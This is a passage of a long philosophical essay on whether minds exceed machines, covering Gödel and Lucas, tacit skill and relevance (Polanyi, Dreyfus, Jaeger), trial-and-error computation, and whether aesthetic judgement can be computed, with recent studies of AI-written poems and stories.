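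Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine and can solve every mathematical problem, but he accepted that he had not proved this. He allowed that a finite rule might produce everything people can prove. If so, people might fully understand how the brain carries out the rule. They could also check its results one by one, and experience might convince them that the rule is always right, but they could never prove that it is.

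Gödel called the disjunction a "mathematically established fact", and Koellner agrees that it follows from the assumptions about the idealised mathematician. George Boolos objected that it is unclear what it means for a mind to be equivalent to a machine, and accepted the conclusion only as a claim about which theorems minds and machines can produce. Salmon finds this version trivial because it would apply equally to a room full of monkeys at typewriters. He argues that Gödel's claim about what people can know with certainty is also secure.

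There is thus broad agreement that the disjunction holds if there is a definite set of statements that an idealised mind can prove, all of them true. Koellner doubts that the idea of such a mind is clear enough. Even if it is, the incompleteness theorems don't determine which half of the disjunction is true.

### Proof and other abilities

A sound version of Lucas's argument would show that, for every machine, an idealised mathematician can prove some statement of arithmetic that the machine can't. Lucas claims that no single machine can do everything a mind can. He accepts that a machine could simulate any particular piece of human behaviour, and that machines may do many things better than people. He describes the question a machine can't answer as "rather niggling, even trivial".

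He even accepts that engineers might build a mind from very complicated hardware, but he would no longer call it a machine if it could answer its own Gödel question.

Koellner points out that the debate is only about mathematical results, not about creativity, moral judgement or falling in love. A machine could recognise faces, hold a conversation and prove more theorems than all the mathematicians who have ever lived without needing to prove its Gödel sentence.

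## Skill that cannot be put into words

Lucas and Penrose argued from mathematical theorems. Other critics of machine intelligence start from ordinary skills. Most people can recognise a friend, and many can ride a bicycle, but nobody can fully explain how they do it. Whether this limits machines depends on what counts as an algorithmic description of a skill. It could be:

- a rule that people can state and follow;
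- a program that produces the behaviour;
- a procedure that always finds the ideal answer.

Children learn long division as a list of steps, a computer can carry out those steps, and they always give the right answer. Programs can also perform many skills for which there is no rule that anyone could teach.

### Faces, bicycles and conversation

Phones can recognise their owners' faces, although nobody wrote down what makes a face recognisable. Developers give a network many photographs of known people, and training adjusts its weights until it can tell the people apart. A person could, in principle, carry out the resulting program with pencil and paper. But if it needed a billion multiplications per photograph, doing one every ten seconds without a break would take more than 300 years and teach the person nothing useful about faces. No procedure, and no person who sees only the photograph,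 can always find the right answer, because identical twins could produce the same photograph.

Physics relates a bicycle's speed and lean to the curve it must follow to stay balanced. A bicycle leaning 10 degrees needs a curve with a radius of about 14 metres at 5 metres per second, and about 58 metres at 10 metres per second. Engineers have built bicycles that steer themselves using calculations of this kind. Human cyclists don't do the calculation, and learning the formula wouldn't teach anyone to ride.

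Language models hold conversations without a rulebook. The ideal reply to a remark is often unclear because many replies can be equally good, and taste in art raises the same difficulty. *Computational Modeling and Consciousness 5* (2023) takes the success of OpenAI's GPT-4 as evidence that good conversation isn't a sufficient sign of intelligence. This claim about what intelligence requires may be right, but it doesn't dispute that a program can produce good conversation.

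### Polanyi on tacit knowledge

Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, wrote that people know things they cannot tell. He gave the examples of swimming and cycling. He had once asked physicists, engineers and bicycle makers how cyclists keep their balance, and most of them didn't know. He later added that we can pick out a familiar face among a million without being able to say how. Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, thought that science also depends on such skills, which no textbook can replace.

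These claims are about rules that people can state. Trained networks show that a machine can have a skill that nobody can put into words. They also support Polanyi's original observation, since developers can't write the rule for recognizing a face and so train networks on examples instead. People who label the photographs pass on their skill without describing it, much as a master does with an apprentice.

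### Dreyfus on expertise and relevance

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began criticising AI research in 1965, when most programs followed rules and used facts that programmers had written out. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, the 1992 edition of his 1972 book, he argues that people can behave in an orderly way without following rules.

Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart described how a learner driver changes gear at a speed the instructor has specified, while an experienced driver responds to the whole situation without thinking of a rule. An expert asked to state rules may therefore give only those a beginner would use. If so, a program built from those rules will perform like a beginner.

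Dreyfus also argued that rules can't determine what is relevant. "Stay near me" means one thing to a child in a crowd and another to an astronaut exploring the Moon. A programmer could add a rule for using the situation to interpret the phrase. But a situation has countless features, so the program would need another rule to select the ones that matter, then a rule for applying that rule, and so on. Dreyfus thought people avoid this regress because their bodies, needs and habits already make some things stand out.

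Seymour Papert, an AI researcher, criticized Dreyfus's work in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* and complained that people praised it because they liked its conclusions, without caring about the quality of its arguments. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books considered Dreyfus's list of past failures less important than his general argument that failure was inevitable. That argument challenged the assumption that researchers could get from simple tasks to complex ones by continuing the same kind of work.

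Dreyfus was largely right about hand-written rules. The systems that now recognise faces and hold conversations learned to do so from examples. His wider predictions were much less accurate. Language models interpret phrases like "stay near me" in context without being given a list of possible contexts. The coding agents described earlier fix about half of a set of real software bugs, which requires finding the few relevant lines in a large program. Much of this progress came from making the same basic kind of network larger and training it on more data.

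By 1992, Dreyfus was also writing about neural networks. He accepted that they could learn without explicit rules, but argued that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared their needs and had a similar body. Image classifiers give this some support, because a tiny change in the pixels can change their answer. Language models count against it, because they have learned from text alone a great deal about what matters to people. Sharkey argues in *Dreyfus on AI* that Dreyfus was too receptive to neural networks because he paid too little attention to consciousness and mental acts.

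### Whether relevance can be computed

A more recent argument applies to learned systems as well. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, argue that every living thing, from bacteria to people, can determine what is relevant to it, and that no algorithm can fully capture this ability. Their main argument has five steps:

1. Organisms live in a "large world", where nobody could list in advance everything that might matter.
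2. Before an organism can solve a problem, it must frame it, by settling on a goal, some possible actions and the features that matter.
3. An algorithm works only within a frame that someone has already given it, directly or indirectly.
4. An algorithm for choosing the frame would need a frame of its own, and so on without end.
5. Since organisms do find out what is relevant, they must do it in some way that is not algorithmic.

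Jaeger and colleagues define an algorithm as any automatic procedure that a universal Turing machine could run, including rules of thumb that sometimes fail and machine learning without labelled examples. They accept that programs can imitate parts of the process, but not all of it.

The third step is doubtful. A fixed range of possible inputs doesn't limit a program to a fixed list of things that can matter. People use a fixed alphabet of 26 letters to write about things nobody had thought of when it was invented. Training can likewise make a network respond to patterns that no programmer listed.

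Jaeger and colleagues reply that the programmer still supplies the frame indirectly, by choosing the training method and its target. But by their own account, a bacterium swims towards sugar and away from poison because natural selection favoured ancestors that did so, and it neither intends nor understands what it is doing. The regress ends there because the bacterium inherits a mechanism that it didn't have to choose, and a program can likewise start with a built-in learning method. So the regress shows that an agent can't calculate every frame from an earlier one, but not that a computer couldn't run the mechanism the agent starts with.

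A large world can also be computable. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) describes an agent that runs as one part of a larger computation, which is its environment. The environment can be far too complicated for the agent to model fully, even though an algorithm generates both. Jaeger and colleagues also argue that evolution keeps creating possibilities that nobody could have specified beforehand. But a process can be unpredictable and still be computable, since no algorithm can predict what every computer program will do.

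They also build on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen. As *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* explains, Rosen defined an organism as a material system that is "closed to efficient causation", meaning that the system contains whatever produces each of its working parts. In a cell, for example, enzymes help to make other enzymes. He thought the explanation of a machine's parts eventually leads outside the machine, to whoever built it. Rosen concluded that no algorithm can completely model an organism.

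Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart had already challenged this in 2009. They expressed Rosen's closure in the lambda calculus, which Church used to define computability, and argued that nothing in principle prevents a computer from simulating it. They left open whether a fuller definition of life might create an obstacle.

Jaeger and colleagues point out that none of a cell's processes can begin until the others are running, which they call the starting problem. Suppose enzyme A makes enzyme B, and B makes A. A simulation that starts with neither will never produce either, but one that starts with some of each can continue. Real cells avoid the problem in the same way, by inheriting working parts from a parent cell.

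Their argument about goals is harder to assess. They hold that things can be relevant only to a system with its own goals, and that these goals come from having to keep itself alive. A machine's goals come from its makers. This may be an important difference, but a system can still look for what matters to a goal it was given. A chess program is given the goal of winning, and it has to work out which threats matter. If relevance by definition requires something that can die, then ordinary computers lack it, but we can't conclude from this which tasks they can do.

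Jaeger and colleagues nevertheless conclude that purely algorithmic systems able to think and act like people are a "pipe dream". Jaeger had similarly concluded in *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) that present methods can't lead to general intelligence, however large the models become. Neither conclusion fits well with the concession that programs can imitate living things. Showing that imitation must fail at some point would require identifying a task that organisms can do and programs can't. Gödel and Turing each did something comparable, for formal systems and algorithms, by constructing a specific sentence or problem. The 2024 paper compares its argument to Gödel's but contains no such construction.

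Later publications have tended to summarise or borrow from this work without disputing it. *Varieties of agency*, an editorial, restates the argument neutrally. *Realize What Matters* (2026) turns Vervaeke's theory of relevance, on which the argument draws, into computational principles for organising large amounts of information. This is at least an attempt to do with a program what, according to the 2024 paper, a program can only mimic. *Genealogies of organizational closure* treats it as unclear whether computation alone can account for living cognition.

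*What active inference still can't do* (2025) concludes that no framework in cognitive science has explained how people find what is relevant, including active inference, a popular theory of the brain that claims to do so. But this lack of an explanation is not evidence that the process can't be computed. A language model is a program, yet nobody can fully explain how it picks out the relevant part of a long document.

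### Answers that may change

The computer scientist Peter Kugel also thinks that intelligence takes more than computation, which he defines strictly as a process that stops with the right answer. In *It's Time to Think Outside the Computational Box*, he suggests that systems can go beyond computation if they don't have to signal when they have reached their final result, and he thinks this might help them understand their users. His proposal requires neither living matter nor the unknown physics that Penrose hopes for.

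The idea builds on *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, in which the philosopher Hilary Putnam (1965) considers a machine that answers a yes-or-no question but may change its answer finitely many times. Its last answer must be right, but nobody needs to be able to tell which answer is the last. Gold published a paper on the same idea in the same journal issue, two years before his work on learning in the limit.

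Such a machine can settle every case of the halting problem. Given a program and an input, it first answers "does not stop" and then runs the program. If the program stops, the machine changes its answer to "stops". One of the programs below is the five-state Busy Beaver machine that runs for 47,176,870 steps:

| Program | Answer after 1,000 steps | Answer after 50 million steps | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
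| stops after 10 steps | stops | stops | stops |
| five-state Busy Beaver | does not stop | stops | stops |
| runs forever | does not stop | does not stop | does not stop |

The machine can mark "stops" as final, because a program that has stopped can't start again. But it can't mark every correct answer of "does not stop" as final, because that would produce a list of all the programs that never stop, which no algorithm can do. After 1,000 steps, the machine answers "does not stop" for both the Busy Beaver and the program that runs forever, but the Busy Beaver eventually stops.

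The halting problem needs at most one change of answer, but other questions may need more. To decide whether program p stops while program q runs forever, the machine starts with "no", changes to "yes" if p stops, and goes back to "no" if q also stops. Putnam proved that a fixed limit on the number of changes is enough exactly when one can define the "yes" cases by combining listable sets with "and", "or" and "not". Without a fixed limit, trial and error can settle exactly the questions that an ordinary algorithm could decide if it were given the answers to the halting problem.

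Even a trial-and-error machine cannot settle, for every program, whether that program stops on every input. Suppose one could, and that it repeats its current answer at each step. We could then write a program q that runs the machine on the question of whether q itself stops on every input. On input n, q ignores the machine's first n answers and stops as soon as a later answer is "no". If the machine settles on "yes", then for large n every later answer is "yes", so q runs forever and "yes" is wrong. If it settles on "no", q always reaches a later "no" and stops on every input, so "no" is wrong too.

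People often work by trial and error. Scientists replace theories, and someone who has misunderstood a friend's request may realise it only after several more remarks. But this doesn't show that people can settle every case of the halting problem, even given unlimited time. Even if they could, that wouldn't separate them from machines, because an ordinary computer can run the procedure in the table, provided its users treat each answer as provisional.

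The extra power also disappears if there is a deadline. If someone needs an answer within an hour, the procedure becomes an ordinary program that always stops, and it wrongly answers "does not stop" for any program that would have taken longer to stop. The same limit applies to a person who has to act within a lifetime.

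## Whether artistic judgement can be computed

Even a machine that is allowed to change its answer needs a right answer to settle on, and for a poem or a painting there may not be one. It also matters whether we want the machine to make art, predict what people will value, or justify a judgement, because it may be able to do one without the others. A program that prints letters at random would eventually print every sonnet Shakespeare wrote, but it couldn't pick them out. A bookseller's program might predict accurately which novels will sell without being able to write a novel or explain why one is good.

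### Taste and rules

The idea that beauty depends on how an object's parts relate to one another goes back to the Pythagorean tradition, according to McMahon's *Towards a Unified Theory of Beauty*. That tradition dominated thinking about beauty until the end of the eighteenth century, but nobody working in it could state necessary and sufficient conditions for an object to be beautiful.

Immanuel Kant made a stronger claim in his *Critique of the Power of Judgment* of 1790. He thought that if you dislike a poem, a friend could never oblige you to find it beautiful by quoting famous critics and showing that it obeys all their rules. You have to hear the poem and feel pleasure in it yourself. Similarly, finding every rose you have seen beautiful doesn't prove that the next one will be, because it only summarizes your separate judgements. Even so, a person who calls a rose beautiful expects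 everyone to agree, unlike a person who likes a certain wine.

Kant claims that nothing can prove to someone that a thing is beautiful. A program could still output "beautiful" for exactly those roses that people find beautiful, without proving anything. Kant would deny that the program was exercising taste, since it feels no pleasure, but this objection concerns what taste is and doesn't limit which outputs a program can produce.

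In 1959 the philosopher Frank Sibley argued that no list of features that people can recognise without taste is ever enough to establish that a word such as "delicate", "graceful" or "garish" applies to a thing. One vase may be delicate because of its pale colours and thin curves, but another vase with pale colours and thin curves may be insipid. Features of this kind can only rule a description out. For example, a picture in nothing but pale colours can't be garish.

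Sibley accepted that a vase's delicacy depends on its shape and colours. He denied only that someone who understands the word "delicate" could work out from a description, without looking, whether it applies. His view is therefore compatible with a program that labels photographs of vases using the colour values of pixels, which anyone can read without taste. Two photographs that are the same in every pixel can't show one delicate vase and one insipid one, so some function from pixels to labels exists, provided people agree on the labels.

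He considered a person without taste who observes what critics say and builds up rules of thumb. He thought such a person might often say the right thing by intelligent guessing, but that a slight change in the object could make the guess wrong at any time. This describes an image classifier well, including its vulnerability to small changes in the pixels.

In 1950 Turing distinguished rules of conduct, which a person can consciously follow, from laws of nature that describe how a person behaves. He said that people confuse the two when they argue that humans can't be machines because nobody can write down rules of conduct for every situation. Kant and Sibley both deny that there are rules of conduct for taste, but neither gives a reason to think that a person's taste obeys no laws, or that a program couldn't imitate it.

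### Myhill's three classes

An argument that does aim to exclude programs has to use the theory of computation. Myhill (1952), in *Some Philosophical Implications of Mathematical Logic*, sorted properties into three classes according to what an algorithm can do with them:

| Class | What an algorithm can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decidable | tell whether any given thing has the property | being a proof in Peano arithmetic |
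| Only listable | print everything that has it, without being able to recognise everything that lacks it | being provable in Peano arithmetic |
| Prospective | neither | being a true statement of arithmetic |

Truth in arithmetic belongs in the last class because arithmetic can express "program p never stops". If an algorithm could list all the true statements of arithmetic, we could pick out the ones of this form and list all the programs that never stop, which is impossible.

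Myhill put beauty in the same class as arithmetical truth and compared a school of art to a formal system. A school's rules permit certain works, just as axioms and rules of inference permit certain theorems, and an algorithm could list the works they permit. If a school permitted every beautiful work and no ugly one, the algorithm would list everything beautiful. No algorithm can do that if beauty is prospective, so every school would either leave out some beauty or let in some ugliness. Myhill summed up this outlook in the motto "No non-poetic account of reality can be complete" (quoted in *The Beauty of Mathematics*, Wolkenhauer, 2009).

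The classification doesn't imply that beauty is vague. Myhill warned that a problem being unsolvable doesn't mean "yes" and "no" are both wrong answers. Every statement of arithmetic is true or false, even though no algorithm can tell which in every case. Similarly, every work could be definitely beautiful or definitely not, even if no algorithm could sort them.

### Every possible letter A

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter applied the idea to the shapes of letters, a much simpler subject than beauty. The computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote Metafont, a program that draws letters using adjustable parameters, or "knobs". Knuth printed a psalm in which 28 knobs changed slightly from each character to the next, so that an old-fashioned typeface gradually became a modern one. He also mentioned, half in jest, a typeface a quarter of the way from Baskerville to Helvetica.

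Hofstadter (1982), in *Metafont, Metamathematics, and Metaphysics*, objected that this would be far harder than the psalm suggests, because all the letters in the psalm are variations on one typeface, which Knuth had used to choose the knobs. To mix two existing typefaces, a designer must find features that both share, and every setting in between must also give a recognisable letter. Baskerville has a round dot on its i and a long flourish for the tail of its Q, while Helvetica has a square dot and a short, straight tail. Hofstadter thought mixing two fairly similar typefaces might be manageable, but no set of knobs could cover every possible A.

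A program that prints all possible patterns of black and white dots on grids of every size will produce every A, but also every K and every picture of a frog. A program that prints only A's is easy to write too. The difficulty is to get all the A's and nothing else, which Hofstadter compares to proving all the truths of arithmetic and no falsehoods. He suggests that the categories "A", "chair" and "waltz" are all productive sets. A set is productive if there is a mechanical way to take any algorithm that lists only members of the set and find a member it misses. The truths of arithmetic form such a set, because from a sound formal system we can construct a true Gödel sentence that the system doesn't prove.

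Hofstadter applies his claim to people as well as machines, writing that no finite being could possess a recipe for all possible A's. If he is right, the limit gives human artists no advantage over programs.

### An analogy without a proof

Hofstadter says that his claim is a metaphor and that nobody can prove it mathematically. Myhill's classification of beauty is also an analogy. Gödel's theorem comes with a method for constructing a true statement that a formal system cannot prove. A similar theorem about art would need a method that takes the rules of any school and constructs a beautiful work that they forbid. Artists sometimes break a school's rules and produce something beautiful, but this shows only that those particular rules were incomplete.

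It is also hard to see why beauty would be uncomputable in the way that arithmetical truth is. We could invent a standard of beauty that no algorithm can apply, such as calling a poem beautiful exactly when it ends with the text of a program that never stops, but readers don't judge poems that way.

A further problem is that any finite set is decidable, because an algorithm can contain a table of all its members. A grid of 20 by 20 dots allows about 10¹²⁰ patterns. If it is settled which of them are A's, some program classifies every pattern correctly, although nobody could write out the table. Finer grids don't help the argument much, since beyond a certain point the eye can't see the extra detail. Literature has a similar limit, since someone who read 250 words a minute for a hundred years without sleeping would get through about 13 billion words. There are only finitely many texts of that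 length or shorter, so Myhill's classes can matter only for works too long for anyone to read.

One could defend the more modest idea that no short program separates A's from everything else, or good poems from bad ones. This would explain why 28 knobs are too few and why critics' rules always have exceptions, but a longer program with billions of adjustable numbers might still succeed. *Metamagical Themas, 40 Years Later* (2022) answers Hofstadter in this way, pointing out that a neural network trained on many typefaces can now move smoothly between any two. Such a network isn't a counterexample to Hofstadter's full claim, because nobody has shown that it can produce every possible A, but it does undermine his use of mixed typefaces as evidence.

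Finally, people disagree about art. If one reader finds a poem beautiful and another finds it dull, a program has no single function to compute until someone decides whose judgement counts. Hofstadter replies that mathematicians also disagree about whether some statements are true, such as the axiom of choice. But the comparison with Gödel's theorem relies on the truths of ordinary arithmetic, where a statement that a program never stops is true or false regardless of anyone's opinion.

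The mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota went further than Hofstadter, at least for mathematics. Wolkenhauer quotes Rota's view that a theorem's beauty is as objective as its truth, because the mathematical community agrees on both. This is hard to accept for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, since Lean could check that it was correct but nothing comparable could check that it was beautiful. The theorem would be just as true if its proof were ugly, despite G. H. Hardy's remark that ugly mathematics has no permanent place.

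### Birkhoff's formula

The mathematician George David Birkhoff tried to calculate beauty directly. In a book of 1933 he proposed that the aesthetic measure of an object is its order divided by its complexity. For a polygon, the complexity is the number of different straight lines that contain its sides. The order is a total of points for various kinds of regularity. A square and an equilateral triangle, each resting on one side, score as follows:

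| | Square | Triangle |
|---|---|---|
| Left-right symmetry | 1 | 1 |
| Balance | 1 | 1 |
| Rotational symmetry | 2 | 1.5 |
| Sides along a horizontal and vertical grid | 2 | 0 |
| Deduction for unsatisfactory features | 0 | 0 |
| Order | 6 | 3.5 |
| Complexity | 4 | 3 |
| Order ÷ complexity | 1.5 | 1.17 |

A shape's points for rotational symmetry are half the number of positions in which it looks the same during a full turn. The square has four such positions and gets two points, while the triangle has three and gets one and a half.

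This formula gives a computable ranking, but the ranking isn't a convincing account of beauty. A rectangle twice as long as it is wide and one three times as long as it is wide both score 1.25, though designers care a great deal about proportions. Dividing by complexity also favours plain shapes. A cross with four equal arms has the same order as the square, but its sides lie on eight lines, so it scores only 0.75. In the early 1940s the psychologist Hans Eysenck concluded that multiplying order by complexity fitted people's preferences better. The cross would then score 48 and the square 24.

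Birkhoff also had to choose new kinds of order and complexity for vases, melodies and verse. His formula divides order by complexity, but a person with taste has to decide what counts as each.

### Learning what people like

With a learned predictor, people no longer make this decision themselves. Developers train a network on works that people have rated. In 2017 Hossein Talebi and Peyman Milanfar of Google did this with about 250,000 photographs that users of a photography website had scored from 1 to 10. Their network predicts the distribution of a photograph's scores, so it can distinguish a picture that everyone finds average from one that people either love or hate. On new photographs, the correlation between predicted and actual average scores was about 0.6.

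The highest accuracy such a predictor can reach depends on how much people agree. Suppose 75 per cent of readers prefer one story to another. Two readers picked at random will make the same choice only 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). The best possible predictor of one random reader's choice always picks the more popular story and is right 75 per cent of the time. If the task is instead to predict what the majority prefers, a perfect score is possible. An accuracy of 75 per cent could therefore be the best possible or quite poor, depending on the task.

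Daniel Fein and colleagues tested language models as judges of stories in 2025, using 2,480 pairs from a Reddit forum where users vote for their favourites. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model tested without special training, picked the more popular story 73 per cent of the time. Models the researchers had trained on similar pairs reached 78 per cent. Votes are an imperfect measure of quality because stories posted early get more readers, though the researchers tried to correct for this.

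Some of this success may come from easy clues. Another benchmark from 2025, WritingPreferenceBench, contains 1,800 pairs of texts in English and Chinese. The texts in each pair are similar in length and free of obvious mistakes, so they differ mainly in qualities such as style and originality. General language models agreed with the human preference only 53.9 per cent of the time on average, barely better than chance. Some models trained to reason about a text before judging it did much better, and the best agreed about 82 per cent of the time. The general models' weak results therefore don't show that the preferences were unpredictable. These models look more like Sibley's person without taste, whose rules of thumb stop working when the usual signs are missing.

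### Blind tests of poems and stories

The results of experiments on AI writing also vary greatly depending on who judges. In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery showed 1,634 people poems by ten well-known English-language poets, mixed with imitations by GPT-3.5, by then an old model. Participants correctly identified whether the author was human or AI 46.6 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance. Another 696 people rated poems for qualities such as rhythm and beauty, and on average rated the AI poems higher. But people who were told that a poem was by AI rated it lower, whether or not it was.

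Most of these readers had little experience of poetry. Porter and Machery suggest that they preferred the AI poems because they found them easier to understand, and that they mistook the difficulty of the human poems for machine incoherence. The experiment is good evidence of what such readers like, but it shows that GPT-3.5 wrote better poems than Emily Dickinson only if the preference of inexperienced readers is the standard.

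Experts have judged language models' writing more harshly. Also in 2024, Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues asked ten experts on creative writing to assess 48 stories, 12 from *The New Yorker* and 36 from language models. The experts applied 14 yes-or-no tests, such as whether a story's ending feels natural and earned. The models' stories passed between a tenth and a third as many tests as the *New Yorker* stories. When language models applied the same tests, their verdicts did not correlate positively with the experts'. The experts agreed with one another only moderately on individual tests.

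A year later, Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon found that experts' preference for human writing could be reversed. Writers with graduate training and several AI models each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 award-winning authors. Then 28 experts and 131 other readers compared passages in pairs without knowing who had written them. When the models had only instructions and examples, the experts strongly preferred the human writing, while the other readers' preferences were mixed. After the researchers trained a version of ChatGPT on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI passages, by a wide margin for closeness to the author's style and by a smaller one for quality.

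This is strong evidence that programs can write what trained judges value. However, it covers only short passages, not the structure of a whole novel. The program also had to imitate an existing author, and it had learned the style from books that a person had written.

### Reasons

A program that predicts every verdict correctly may still be unable to explain why a work is good. Turing thought that questioning the program could test this. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. In response, Turing imagined an examiner questioning a machine that had written "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner says that "a winter's day" would scan, but the machine replies that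 nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine explains that the phrase means a typical winter's day.

These are real reasons, and language models can now give reasons of this kind. A person can check that "spring" spoils the metre without knowing how the machine works. The stated reasons may still not be what produced the machine's choice, since a model could pick a word for one reason and give another afterwards, as people do.

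Sibley argues that critics help others see a work's grace by pointing to a line or a colour, or by offering a comparison, rather than by proving that the work is graceful. A program's remark can have the same effect even if the program has seen nothing, but it can't provide testimony. When a friend says that a film moved her to tears, part of the recommendation is that she had the experience, and nobody knows whether a language model has any experiences. Turing replied to Jefferson that if we demand certainty about this, we can't be sure that other people feel anything either. That is a fair point about certainty, but we have more reason to attribute feelings like ours to other people than to a program, because their bodies and brains are similar to ours.

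### Lady Lovelace's objection

Ada Lovelace wrote in the 1840s that the Analytical Engine, the mechanical computer Charles Babbage had designed, had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing replied that she was describing the evidence she had, and that it didn't follow that no machine could ever be original. He also argued that the Engine, with enough speed and memory, could have imitated any other digital computer, so if some digital computer can do original work, the Engine could have done it too.

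Turing also doubted that human work is as original as it seems, since it may grow from a teacher's ideas or follow from well-known principles. He answered the claim that machines can never surprise us by saying that they often surprised him. He thought the claim depended on a mistaken assumption, to which mathematicians and philosophers are prone, that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. A programmer can know every instruction in a program without knowing what it will do.

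Trained networks weaken the objection further. They can imitate an author's style, and nobody knew how to order them to do that except by training them.

But surprise is a low standard for originality, because a program that prints random words meets it. Kant, writing about human artists, thought fine art requires genius, which produces something no existing rule could yield. Because nonsense can also be original, he added that the work must serve as a model for others. He also believed geniuses can't explain how they found their ideas, so a program's inability to explain itself wouldn't count against it.

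Whether a work becomes a model for others depends on what happens after it appears, so it is hard to predict from past ratings. In 1863 the jury of the Paris Salon, France's official art exhibition, rejected Édouard Manet's *Le Déjeuner sur l'herbe*, which later painters studied and reworked. A program trained on the jury's earlier decisions might well have predicted the rejection, but it would have misjudged the painting's later reputation, as the jurors did even though they had seen the painting itself.
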